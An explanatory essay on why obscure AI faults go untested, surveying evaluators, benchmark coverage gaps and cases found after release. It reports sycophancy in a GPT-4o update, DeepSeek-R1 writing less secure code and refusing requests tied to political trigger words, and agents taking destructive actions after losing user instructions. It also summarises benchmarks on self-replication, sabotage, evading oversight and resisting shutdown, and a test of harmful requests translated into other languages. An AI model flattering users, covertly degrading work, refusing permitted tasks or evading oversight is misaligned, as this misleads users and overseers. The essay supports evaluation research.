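# Who checks the obscure AI behaviours that no evaluator has reason to examine

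## What is a low-salience AI behaviour, and who tests AI systems?

People test artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find out what the systems do, ideally before a fault hurts anyone. A modern chatbot answers questions on almost any subject in dozens of languages, so no team can try everything. Testers tend to look where they expect trouble, where someone pays them to look, or where the public is watching, and plenty of behaviour meets none of these conditions.

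In an invented example, a popular chatbot answers most questions about animal medicine well, but for one species of chameleon it nearly always recommends ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller, because it uses the figure for a different reptile. Only a few dozen veterinarians regularly treat the species, and in a given year five of them ask the chatbot about the drug. Four know the right dose and ignore the answer. The fifth follows it, the animal dies, and the vet attributes the death to the animal's original illness.

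Software makers increasingly build language models into veterinary "scribes", programs that transcribe consultations and draft clinical notes, according to *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners' medical questions*.

The dosing error is a low-salience behaviour, meaning something an AI system does that no tester has a particular reason to look for, whether or not it is harmful. The same chatbot may also get the keys of a few Welsh hymn tunes wrong, which is just as obscure but hurts nobody. The harm depends on what happens when somebody relies on the answer. People mostly hear of obscure faults after they have hurt someone, so the famous examples make obscurity look more dangerous than it is. A lack of complaints can also make these faults seem less dangerous than they are, since the vet in the invented case doesn't know there is anything to complain about.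 Salience also changes with time. If a newspaper printed the chameleon story, testers would have a reason to look for the error, and it would stop being low-salience even if nobody corrected it.

### Four reasons a behaviour goes unexamined

Some behaviours are rare in every field. A chatbot might drop the word "not" from a summary only when the document is very long, mixes two alphabets and contains a table. Such a document can turn up in law, cookery or tax, but nobody in those fields sees enough of them to notice a pattern. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail, because there are too many possible uses. One of their examples is a system whose safety training failed when researchers rephrased harmful requests in the past tense.

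Other behaviours are common, but only in a small domain, meaning a subject, language, profession or setting in which people use the system. The chameleon error is one example. Its overall rate can match that of a fault that is rare in every domain. Suppose the chatbot holds five billion conversations a year, five of them are about this drug and this species, and it errs in nine out of ten such conversations. The error then occurs in 0.9 of every billion conversations. A tester who sampled conversations at random would need about 1.1 billion of them, on average, to find either this error or a fault that occurs at the same rate across all subjects.

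A reptile vet would find the dosing error with one or two questions, but would have no advantage in finding the random fault. The remedy for the random fault is more testing, while the dosing error needs the right tester. The same few dozen vets also encounter the dosing error almost every time they ask, whereas the random fault is spread thinly across all users.

Standard tests also tend to omit small domains. Developers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the makers of well-known benchmarks often take their questions from school and professional exams or from Wikipedia trivia, which leaves out local histories, indigenous knowledge of plants and niche technical specifications.

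A behaviour can also be frequent and affect a great many people, yet go untested because it is not named on any harm list, the set of named risks that a test, policy or benchmark covers. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that testers who work from such a list, human or automated, will miss any harm that is not on it, however hard they search. He cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with 118 people from India and the United States, in which AI writing assistants pushed people's prose towards Western styles and helped the American participants more. These effects do not fit easily under fraud, weapons or deception. Broader headings only partly solve the problem. Recommending an overdose for a chameleon would count as one of the "errors that harm the user or their property", but a tester would still have to think of asking about chameleons to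 find it.

Finally, people may know about a behaviour while nobody is responsible for it. Gaikwad gives the example of pulse oximeters, devices that read blood oxygen through the skin, which manufacturers calibrated mostly on light-skinned people. Researchers documented the resulting error in 2005, but no fix followed. In 2020 another team reported that the devices showed dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Responsibility for AI is, if anything, less clear. Bengio and colleagues describe it as spread over the model's developer, the firm that builds an application on the model, the organisation that deploys the application, and the user. A vet with a complaint about the chameleon dose could reasonably send it to any of the first three, and each could reasonably pass it on.

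These reasons apply together to the dosing error. It is in a small domain, nobody has listed it, and if a vet reported it, there might well be nobody responsible for dealing with it.

### Who tests, and what gives them a reason to look

An evaluation is any planned test of what an AI system does, before or after release. First-party evaluation is testing by the system's developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else.

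**Developers' own teams** do much of the testing before release. They run benchmarks and do red-teaming, which means deliberately searching a system for failures, by hand or with software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The paper complains that AI red-teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in the model itself and neglects the people and institutions around it. A developer's team looks for whatever could embarrass the company, break its published safety policy or block a launch. It also works under time pressure, because a rival that tests less can release sooner.

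**Contracted evaluators** are outside organisations that a developer invites in. Their number and access grew quickly in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment (whether they pursue what people intend).

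What these evaluators look for depends on scope, the written rule for which faults or questions a test, audit or bounty accepts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot that assigns six people to one family of behaviours, a model's attempts to subvert its own or its successors' alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended).

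OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, quotes a later OpenAI document that asks assessors to "identify risks we may have missed". However, that document also names four areas for the work, and a risk the company has missed within those areas is different from one outside them. When an assessment has only a few people and a few months, it is understandable to put the subversion of human control ahead of a subject such as reptile medicine.

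**Auditors** overlap with contracted evaluators, but they must also reach a judgement about the system or organisation they examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should have deep access to confidential information to check developers' safety claims, because companies should not assess themselves. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also warn that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

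**Government institutes**, such as the UK AI Security Institute, answer to ministers, who worry first about national security and public safety. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the institute helps to run, reflects a similar priority. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capability, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a wider brief. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered.

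**Academics** need results they can publish and others will cite, so they favour questions that many people already ask. **Bounty hunters** earn money through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report qualifying faults. Several AI developers run these programmes, and a sensible hunter spends no time on faults the offer excludes. **Journalists** need a fault that readers will understand and care about, preferably with a victim who is willing to be interviewed.

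**Users** have the most obvious motive for testing, because they need the system to work. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) classified 58% of the risks that users had reported about language models as problems of validity and reliability, which include misread prompts and ignored instructions. Users also know things that testers do not. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) calls this "situated knowledge", an understanding of the setting that comes from using the system in it every day. Small groups of experts carry out most formal audits of algorithms, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), and they can miss behaviour that arises only in a particular context, or that only people in that context recognise as harmful. The chameleon dose is an example of the second kind, because very few people can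 see that the number is wrong, although anyone can get the chatbot to produce it.

### From noticing to repair

Deliberately fixing a behaviour takes five steps. Someone notices the behaviour, names it, measures it and reports it to a person or company that can act, who then fixes it. Losses at each step compound. If every step succeeded half the time, independently of the others, one behaviour in 32 would be fixed.

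AI failures can be hard to notice. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to classify 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. In one recurring pattern, the user accepted a confident wrong answer, as the fifth vet did.

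The 79% should be read with caution because in most of the conversations the user wrote only one message, and so could not have complained in the chat. Among longer conversations the share fell to 50%, which means a company that relies on complaints would still miss half the failures. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. Failures were much rarer, but the great majority of them were again invisible. The high share of invisible failures is weaker evidence here, because all 2,000 prompts came from single-message conversations.

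A person who notices an error must also recognise it as part of a broader pattern. One of the four vets who knew the right dose probably thought "the chatbot got that wrong" and moved on. A more useful description would be "when the chatbot lacks data on a species, it borrows a dose from another one", because a tester would then know what to try next and see that other species may be at risk. Gaikwad thinks that spotting a missing category usually takes familiarity with a place where its absence causes trouble. The vets have that familiarity, but nobody has asked them to suggest categories.

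To get from an anecdote to a rate, someone has to measure how often the error occurs, for which drugs and species, and under which phrasings. That requires writing the questions and the correct answers, and the answers are harder. For this chameleon, perhaps a few dozen people could do it, and they are busy running clinics. Brundage and colleagues also caution that changes to a model, to the software around it or to users' habits can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

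The report then has to reach somebody with the power to change the system. A bounty programme may exclude wrong answers from its scope. If the report is in scope, someone has to triage it, which means deciding whether the problem is real, serious and worth fixing, and that person probably knows nothing about reptiles. Failures can also be recorded in public AI incident databases, but coverage is uneven. Gaikwad notes that maintainers fill these databases mostly from English-language news, so a harm that no English-speaking reporter has covered may never enter them.

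Even when a developer accepts a report, it may not fix the underlying problem. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming is only a performance unless the organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused a new problem. A developer might correct the one dose that the vet reported but leave the borrowing habit in place for every other species.

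Repair can also happen without any of these steps. Developers often retrain their models, and Potts and Sudhof found lower failure rates in newer models, which suggests that many errors disappear without anyone reporting them. The next version of the chatbot may give the right dose for the chameleon, but nobody would know, and nobody would be checking whether a later version went back to the old dose.

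## What do AI evaluations cover, and what do they leave out?

Several research teams have measured how much AI evaluations cover. Each team started with a list of risks and calculated the share that the tests covered, which is what "coverage" usually means.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), an early study from the AI developer Google DeepMind, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and described three gaps. Few evaluations dealt with anything other than text, and several ethical and social risks had no evaluation at all. Most evaluations also tested the model in isolation from the setting in which people use it. Testers who consider only the model have little reason to think about unusual settings such as reptile clinics.

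Later counts are more detailed, but two seem to disagree about bias. One found that developers say little about it, and the other found that bias tests crowd out tests for other risks.

### What developers publish about their models

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them third-party studies and leaderboards. They scored each document from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about each of seven kinds of social impact. A document scored 0 if it said nothing, and 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias". It scored 2 for a concrete result, such as a percentage on a named benchmark, with little about the method, and 3 if a reader could understand the test and put its result in context. They adapted the scale for environmental and financial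 costs, where a document could score 1 by listing the hardware from which a reader might estimate the cost.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party sources 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how the team built its sample. A release report scored 0 on every subject it left out, whereas third-party studies entered the sample because a search had identified them as studies of one of the seven subjects. The averages are therefore good evidence that outsiders explain their tests more fully, but weaker evidence that they cover more subjects.

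The share of release reports with nothing on a subject is a better guide to coverage. The table below gives that share from Reuel and colleagues' data, along with the average score of companies' release reports and the number of third-party results. Each result is one source's assessment of one model on one subject.

| Social impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score of company release reports (0–3) | Third-party results |
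|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Conditions of data and moderation workers | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

Outsiders often test what developers already cover instead of filling the gaps. About half of all third-party results concern sensitive content, the subject developers cover best. Outsiders had produced no results on working conditions, and they would struggle to, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. Outsiders also prefer famous models. The sample contains 242 third-party results on Google's models and one on EuroLLM, a model from a European academic consortium. Google had 15 releases in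 the sample and EuroLLM had one, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

Reporting has also declined over time, though unevenly. The average across all seven subjects was 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022, 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.66 in the next. The 2022 figure is based on only four models, so the overall fall may be smaller than it looks. The fall is clearer in environmental reporting, where the quarterly average was at least 1.4 in the last three quarters of 2022 and below 0.3 in the first three quarters of 2025. Scores for bias also fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but recovered to 1.09 in the third.

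To find out why, the team interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at companies. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the political climate had led the company to play down its work on bias. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies preferred to report nothing. An academic said companies pay attention to sensitive content as part of managing risk, because a chatbot that produces hate speech damages a company's reputation faster than one that works slightly worse for some groups.

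Reputation is only part of the explanation. Interviewees also complained that many of the seven subjects lack good methods, which Reuel and colleagues think is the main problem for privacy and working conditions. The lack of methods can't explain the environmental figures, because developers had already shown they could report them. There were only ten interviewees, all working in North America or Europe, but their accounts fit the pattern in the scores.

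These scores measure what developers publish, which may differ from what they test. A company that studied bias for a year and kept the results private would score 0. Some results also appear late. OpenAI released its GPT-3.5 model without a report, and fairness results followed about a year and a half later. Reuel and colleagues also left out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, because those covered subjects outside the seven they scored, such as biological weapons.

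### What benchmark questions ask about

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted test questions instead of reports, using a list from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code turns the EU's AI Act into specific commitments for developers. It names 13 capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, and nine propensities, or tendencies, such as treating groups of people unfairly.

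The team read the public documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks they used, then chose six benchmarks containing a total of 194,955 questions. Five appeared in those documents, and the sixth was a newer benchmark written by subject experts. Specialists in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled 597 of the questions by hand. The team then had three AI models label the same questions, picked the one that agreed most closely with the specialists, and used it to label the whole collection. A question could receive several labels.

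The model labelled 104,640 questions, or 54%, as tests of hallucination, which means presenting false or unsupported information as fact. It labelled another 56,249, or 29%, as tests of bias. Large benchmarks dominate these totals, so the team also calculated the percentages for each benchmark and averaged them. By that measure, hallucination accounted for 62% and bias for 17%.

Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, accounted for 844 questions, or 0.4%. No question dealt with evading human oversight, with a system copying or improving itself, or with automated AI research. The count of 844 overstates the coverage, because 813 of the questions were labelled as misalignment with human intent, and most of those were exam questions about ethical theories. A model can describe Kant's views correctly and still disobey an instruction to stop.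 The other loss-of-control labels covered only 31 questions.

The large totals also overstate coverage. More than 88,000 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. They count as hallucination tests because a wrong answer is a false statement. Only a few hundred come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to get models to repeat common falsehoods.

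The choice of benchmarks explains some of the gaps. All six consist of fixed questions with known answers, which makes it hard to test whether a system could copy itself to another computer. They also leave out SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which the team's own survey listed as in use at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total of 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons understates what those two companies do. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but they reply that these give the public no evidence that a developer has met its obligations. That is a fair point about accountability, but it means that their count cannot show whether anyone has tested for the behaviours that the benchmarks miss.

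### Is bias neglected, or does it crowd out other risks?

Prandi and colleagues argue that the large number of questions on hallucination, bias and unreliability crowds out the evaluation of other risks. In Reuel and colleagues' sample, two thirds of release reports do not mention bias. Both findings can be true of the same companies in the same year, because Prandi's team counted existing questions and Reuel's team counted reports that mention a subject.

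Most of the difference comes from one benchmark, BBQ, which tests whether a model fills the gaps in ambiguous stories with stereotypes. It supplies 96.4% of all the bias questions. If a developer runs BBQ and prints the percentage in its release report, Reuel and colleagues would give that report a 2 for bias. If the developer never runs BBQ, the report may well get a 0, but the benchmark's 58,492 questions still count in the other study. Prandi and colleagues found BBQ in the documents of only two of the five developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

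The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort. A short program could turn one question about the chameleon's painkiller into 10,000 by changing the animal's name, weight and age, but testers would learn little more than they did from the first few answers. Showing that work on bias displaces work on loss of control would require comparing the staff time and money spent on each, which neither team measured. That claim is therefore unproven, but the finding that most release reports do not cover bias still holds.

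### What newer benchmarks have added

Some of the areas where Prandi and colleagues found no coverage now have some. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email, web browsers and computer code. The paper marks which of ten categories of risk each benchmark mainly addresses.

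Six benchmarks, all from 2025 or 2026, mainly address autonomy and control. They test whether agents can copy themselves, sabotage a task while appearing to cooperate, avoid oversight or resist being shut down. Nine more deal with groups of agents, and several of those test for collusion, another subject on which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. The matrix can't show whether benchmarks cover automated AI research, because Li and colleagues left out those that measure only capabilities.

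RepliBench, one of the six, also shows why counting questions is misleading. Its 86 tasks test whether an agent can obtain computing power, move a model's files and keep a copy of itself running. A count of questions would give BBQ 680 times as much weight as RepliBench.

The Code's four main risks now also have a public index. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) selects 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks and sorts them under weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The paper describes the coverage as still uneven, with some harms weakly represented and others possibly absent. Of the responses that needed an AI judge because there was no fixed answer key, 55% concerned manipulation and fewer than 5% concerned loss of control.

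A risk that has a benchmark may still have had little testing. Emmerson and colleagues reworded each question in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace. They then scored 18 models twice, once using the average result for each question and once using the worst. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower on a 100-point scale. Most benchmarks try only one wording, so they may miss risks that a model handles badly when the question is worded differently.

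Li and colleagues found similar limits in the benchmarks they counted. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run the agent in a simplified test environment, and only five use conditions closer to real use. Twenty-four of the 40 measure safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent that refused every request would look perfectly safe on them. The team also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the safety rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement, the four scored 0.10. Some disagreement is natural because the four cover three different risks, but a good result on one did not predict good results on the others.

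The memory category shows that an ordinary fault can go untested even where there are many benchmarks. Seven benchmarks mainly address memory, and the six devoted entirely to it all test whether an attacker can plant something harmful there. But an agent's memory can also fail without an attacker. Agents can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so their software periodically condenses earlier text into a summary, which may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues point to real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions that their users had expressly ruled out. None of the 40 benchmarks tests for this failure.

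Robustness is the least covered category. It includes whether an agent acts on facts it has made up, and whether it behaves safely in one situation but unsafely in an equivalent one. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none has it as a main aim. This gap matters because a fault that appears only in an odd combination of circumstances would usually belong in this category.

### Risks that a coverage table cannot show

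Coverage is the share of listed risks that evaluations test, so it leaves out any risk that nobody has listed. Prandi and colleagues' six benchmarks contain at least one question for 17 of the Code's 22 capabilities and propensities, or 77%. If the EU added a 23rd that no benchmark touched, coverage would fall to 74% without any change in the tests or the models. That risk would have been just as untested before it was added to the list.

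Comparing lists reveals some gaps. Reuel and colleagues' list includes energy use and the treatment of workers, which the Code's 22 items leave out, while the Code includes self-replication, which Reuel and colleagues leave out. But comparing them can't reveal an item missing from both, and the lists are not very independent. Reuel and colleagues took theirs from an earlier academic taxonomy, Li and colleagues compiled theirs from surveys of the research literature, and Emmerson and colleagues used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from other people's lists. A harm that researchers have not yet written about would not appear in any of them.

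Broad categories can hide faults too. In *Bench-2-CoP*, the chameleon dose would fall under hallucination, the category with the most questions. Splitting hallucination by profession, then by species and drug, would expose the gap. But it would also produce many thousands of categories, nearly all of them empty, with no indication of which ones mattered. The people who decide how finely to divide the list therefore strongly influence how complete the testing looks.

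### How red-teamers choose their harm categories

The people who write these lists often take them from elsewhere. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews reflect academic practice better than practice inside AI companies.

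Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, and they usually adopted the harm categories that came with the prompts. Two participants drew on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, and another used BeaverTails, which sorts its questions into 14 kinds of harm. Others filtered their prompts with classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, and so adopted the classifiers' built-in definitions. The researchers report that participants rarely challenged the definitions they inherited.

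Participants who made their own choices relied on judgement. One concentrated on illegal activity because it seemed more serious and more straightforward than fake news about celebrities. A team building a dataset about social stigmas asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another participant removed 100 copyright prompts from a dataset after disagreeing with its definition of a copyright violation. These decisions are defensible, and any dataset needs some like them, but the next person to reuse the dataset will find only the remaining categories, with little sign of what was removed.

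Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red-teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts, and several named coverage and diversity as goals. But they tended to look for diversity within the categories they already had. One considered a dataset representative because it contained examples of every risk in a published taxonomy. Another had a language model write prompts for each listed risk, which produced a wider range of topics than people had managed alone, but still within the list. Variety within the categories could also be limited. A participant who examined the more than 100 harmful actions in BeaverTails found that many were the same action in different words.

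One participant collected forum discussions in which people described their attempts to manipulate a chatbot, and only then sorted the attempts into six kinds of risk. This method can turn up a harm that nobody had predicted, but it depends heavily on the researcher's judgement in sorting and covers only what those users happened to try. Another participant fixed 22 categories before testing began, which made the plan more systematic but reduced the chance of finding something unexpected.

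Several participants recognised that they lacked the knowledge to judge some harms. One said that a machine cannot reliably tell whether instructions for making poison gas would work, and that a professional needs to judge this. But none of the 22 participants had worked on red-teaming with anyone from outside computer science.

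## Who has found the behaviours that evaluations missed?

Users have found some of the behaviours that evaluations missed, and complained about them. Others were found by organisations running their own tests on one subject they care about, by a security company asking an unusual question, or by chance by researchers working on something else. In the documented cases, the behaviour was discovered between three days and more than two years after release.

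### Complaints from users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, so eager to please that it would endorse a user's doubts, anger or rash plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

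The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. It did well on the standard question sets, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, which compares the ratings and habits of a small group of users trying the new version with everyone else's. Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

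Sycophancy was a known risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section against it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. But nobody had turned sycophancy into a measurement that could stop a release.

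The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this signal favoured agreeable answers and, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then effectively measured whether users liked the updated model, and a model can do well on that test by flattering them.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, and to give more weight to what human testers notice. It also accepted that its evaluations would miss some problems until real use revealed them. Real use revealed the sycophancy within three days because the change affected many kinds of conversation and a huge number of people. The chameleon dose from the invented example could go unnoticed for decades, because only five users a year would see it.

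### People with a stake in a subject

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The nonprofit's founder published the interim results in October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), which covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to ask what voters ask.

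In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. The team also asked four questions in Spanish for Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The products refused to answer, failed or gave no answer on 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

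Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test in early 2024 in which more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 voters' questions to five models. The test found errors that mattered to voters. For example, none of the models correctly said that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls. But elections are not a neglected subject. In August 2026 the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* also examined how well AI products answer voters' questions. A month later, Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) covered a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates as high as 48%.

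Even within elections, the nonprofit's method favoured popular questions. Autocomplete suggests what many people type, and the 63 races were among the most closely watched in the country. The method would probably miss a wrong filing deadline for a rural water board.

African languages have had much less attention. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested guardian models, which are filters that read a chatbot's conversations and flag anything that breaks a set of rules. They started with questions that 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google project. The experts wrote 8,091 questions in seven languages. The project's organisers first chose topics relevant to Africa, then recruited people who knew those topics and trained them to write questions likely to draw a harmful answer (*Amplify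 Initiative*, 2025). One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that youth protects them from the health risks.

Abdullahi and colleagues took a subset of the English questions and had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for each on how a chatbot should respond in the relevant country. Two other models then wrote pairs of conversations, with the chatbot following the rules in one and breaking them in the other. They used Google Translate to put the rules and conversations into African languages. The final test contained 2,307 items in ten of these languages, along with an English version.

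The team tested 15 models on it, eight purpose-built filters and seven general models. They scored each from 0 to 100 with a measure that falls when a model misses violations or raises false alarms. When both the rules and the conversation were in an African language, 14 of the 15 scored lower than in English. The best of them, DeepSeek-3.1, fell from 98 to 81, and one large purpose-built filter fell from 95 to 52. PolyGuard, a multilingual filter, rose from 58 to 61, but only because it had done badly in English. For some of the models, the team also compared error rates between languages, which ranged from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

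Some of the drop may come from poor translation. Four volunteers, each a native speaker of a different language, checked 20 items apiece, and the team used their judgements to set a quality threshold for all the languages. All 435 Swahili items passed, but only 98 of 388 in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja did. The team dropped Tumbuka, another language of Malawi, because nearly all its translations were unusable. The team was right to discard bad translations, but doing so left the least testing for the languages that software handles worst. Abdullahi and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and have released the data, including examples for training better filters. Later work by other researchers includes *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers safety and refusals in African languages.

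A check that takes far fewer resources can also reveal a gap. Gaikwad translated 75 harmful requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog and tested them on a small open model, which took about two hours on a laptop. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the other languages, or 9% of the 375 translated requests. Another AI model graded the answers and no native speaker checked the grading, so the rate for any one language is unreliable. But anyone who speaks a neglected language could repeat the test in it and read the answers themselves.

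### A security firm's unusual question

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Outside testers mostly tried to get it to help with crimes or asked it directly about politics. The security company CrowdStrike wondered whether politically sensitive words would affect how it wrote computer code, a task unrelated to politics.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added short descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan", in 121 combinations. None of the descriptions should have changed the code. The researchers sent every version to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

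When the request didn't describe who the code was for, DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously insecure code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, or 68 of 250 programs. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its visible reasoning.

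CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, though 43% is closer. It is also one of the most striking results among 121 combinations, and results picked out this way tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment. An AI model graded the code and was right about 91% of the time on a sample that a person checked. Its mistakes could inflate the result if it judged code more harshly for mentioning Tibet. Still, several of the subjects the Chinese government finds most sensitive would be unlikely to stand out by chance alone.

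CrowdStrike published its full account ten months after the model's release and advised companies to test coding tools in the setting where they will use them, rather than rely on general benchmarks. DeepSeek could correct the fault in later models, but it can't recall the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

CrowdStrike had a reason to ask this unusual question. Its researchers concede that political biases were "easy to anticipate and thus prove", and they suspect that other models may have their own trigger words. If the word "harpsichord" had the same effect on some model's code, it would be just as dangerous to a harpsichord maker's website, but nobody would think to test that word.

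### Discoveries by accident

In early 2023, two researchers studying how language models represent words found a fault by accident (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*). A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or a few symbols. It stores each token as a list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar lists. The researchers sorted the tokens into groups and looked for the one nearest the middle of each group. The same strange strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". They found nothing useful about the strings on the internet, so they asked ChatGPT. It could not repeat some of them, and gave "distribute" in place of " SolidGoldMagikarp".

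The researchers then asked an older model, a version of GPT-3, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, which they narrowed down to 374 with ChatGPT's help. About 133 of these were "truly weird", meaning that the models stalled, invented other words or answered with insults. The researchers tentatively suggested that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from a broad scrape of the web, including shop databases and game logs, but had trained the models on more carefully selected text, so the models saw some tokens too rarely to learn what to do with them.

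Nobody described the problem publicly until more than two years after GPT-3 became available in 2020. The most visible symptoms were then fixed quickly, and by 14 February 2023 ChatGPT no longer seemed to be affected, although the older models still behaved strangely.

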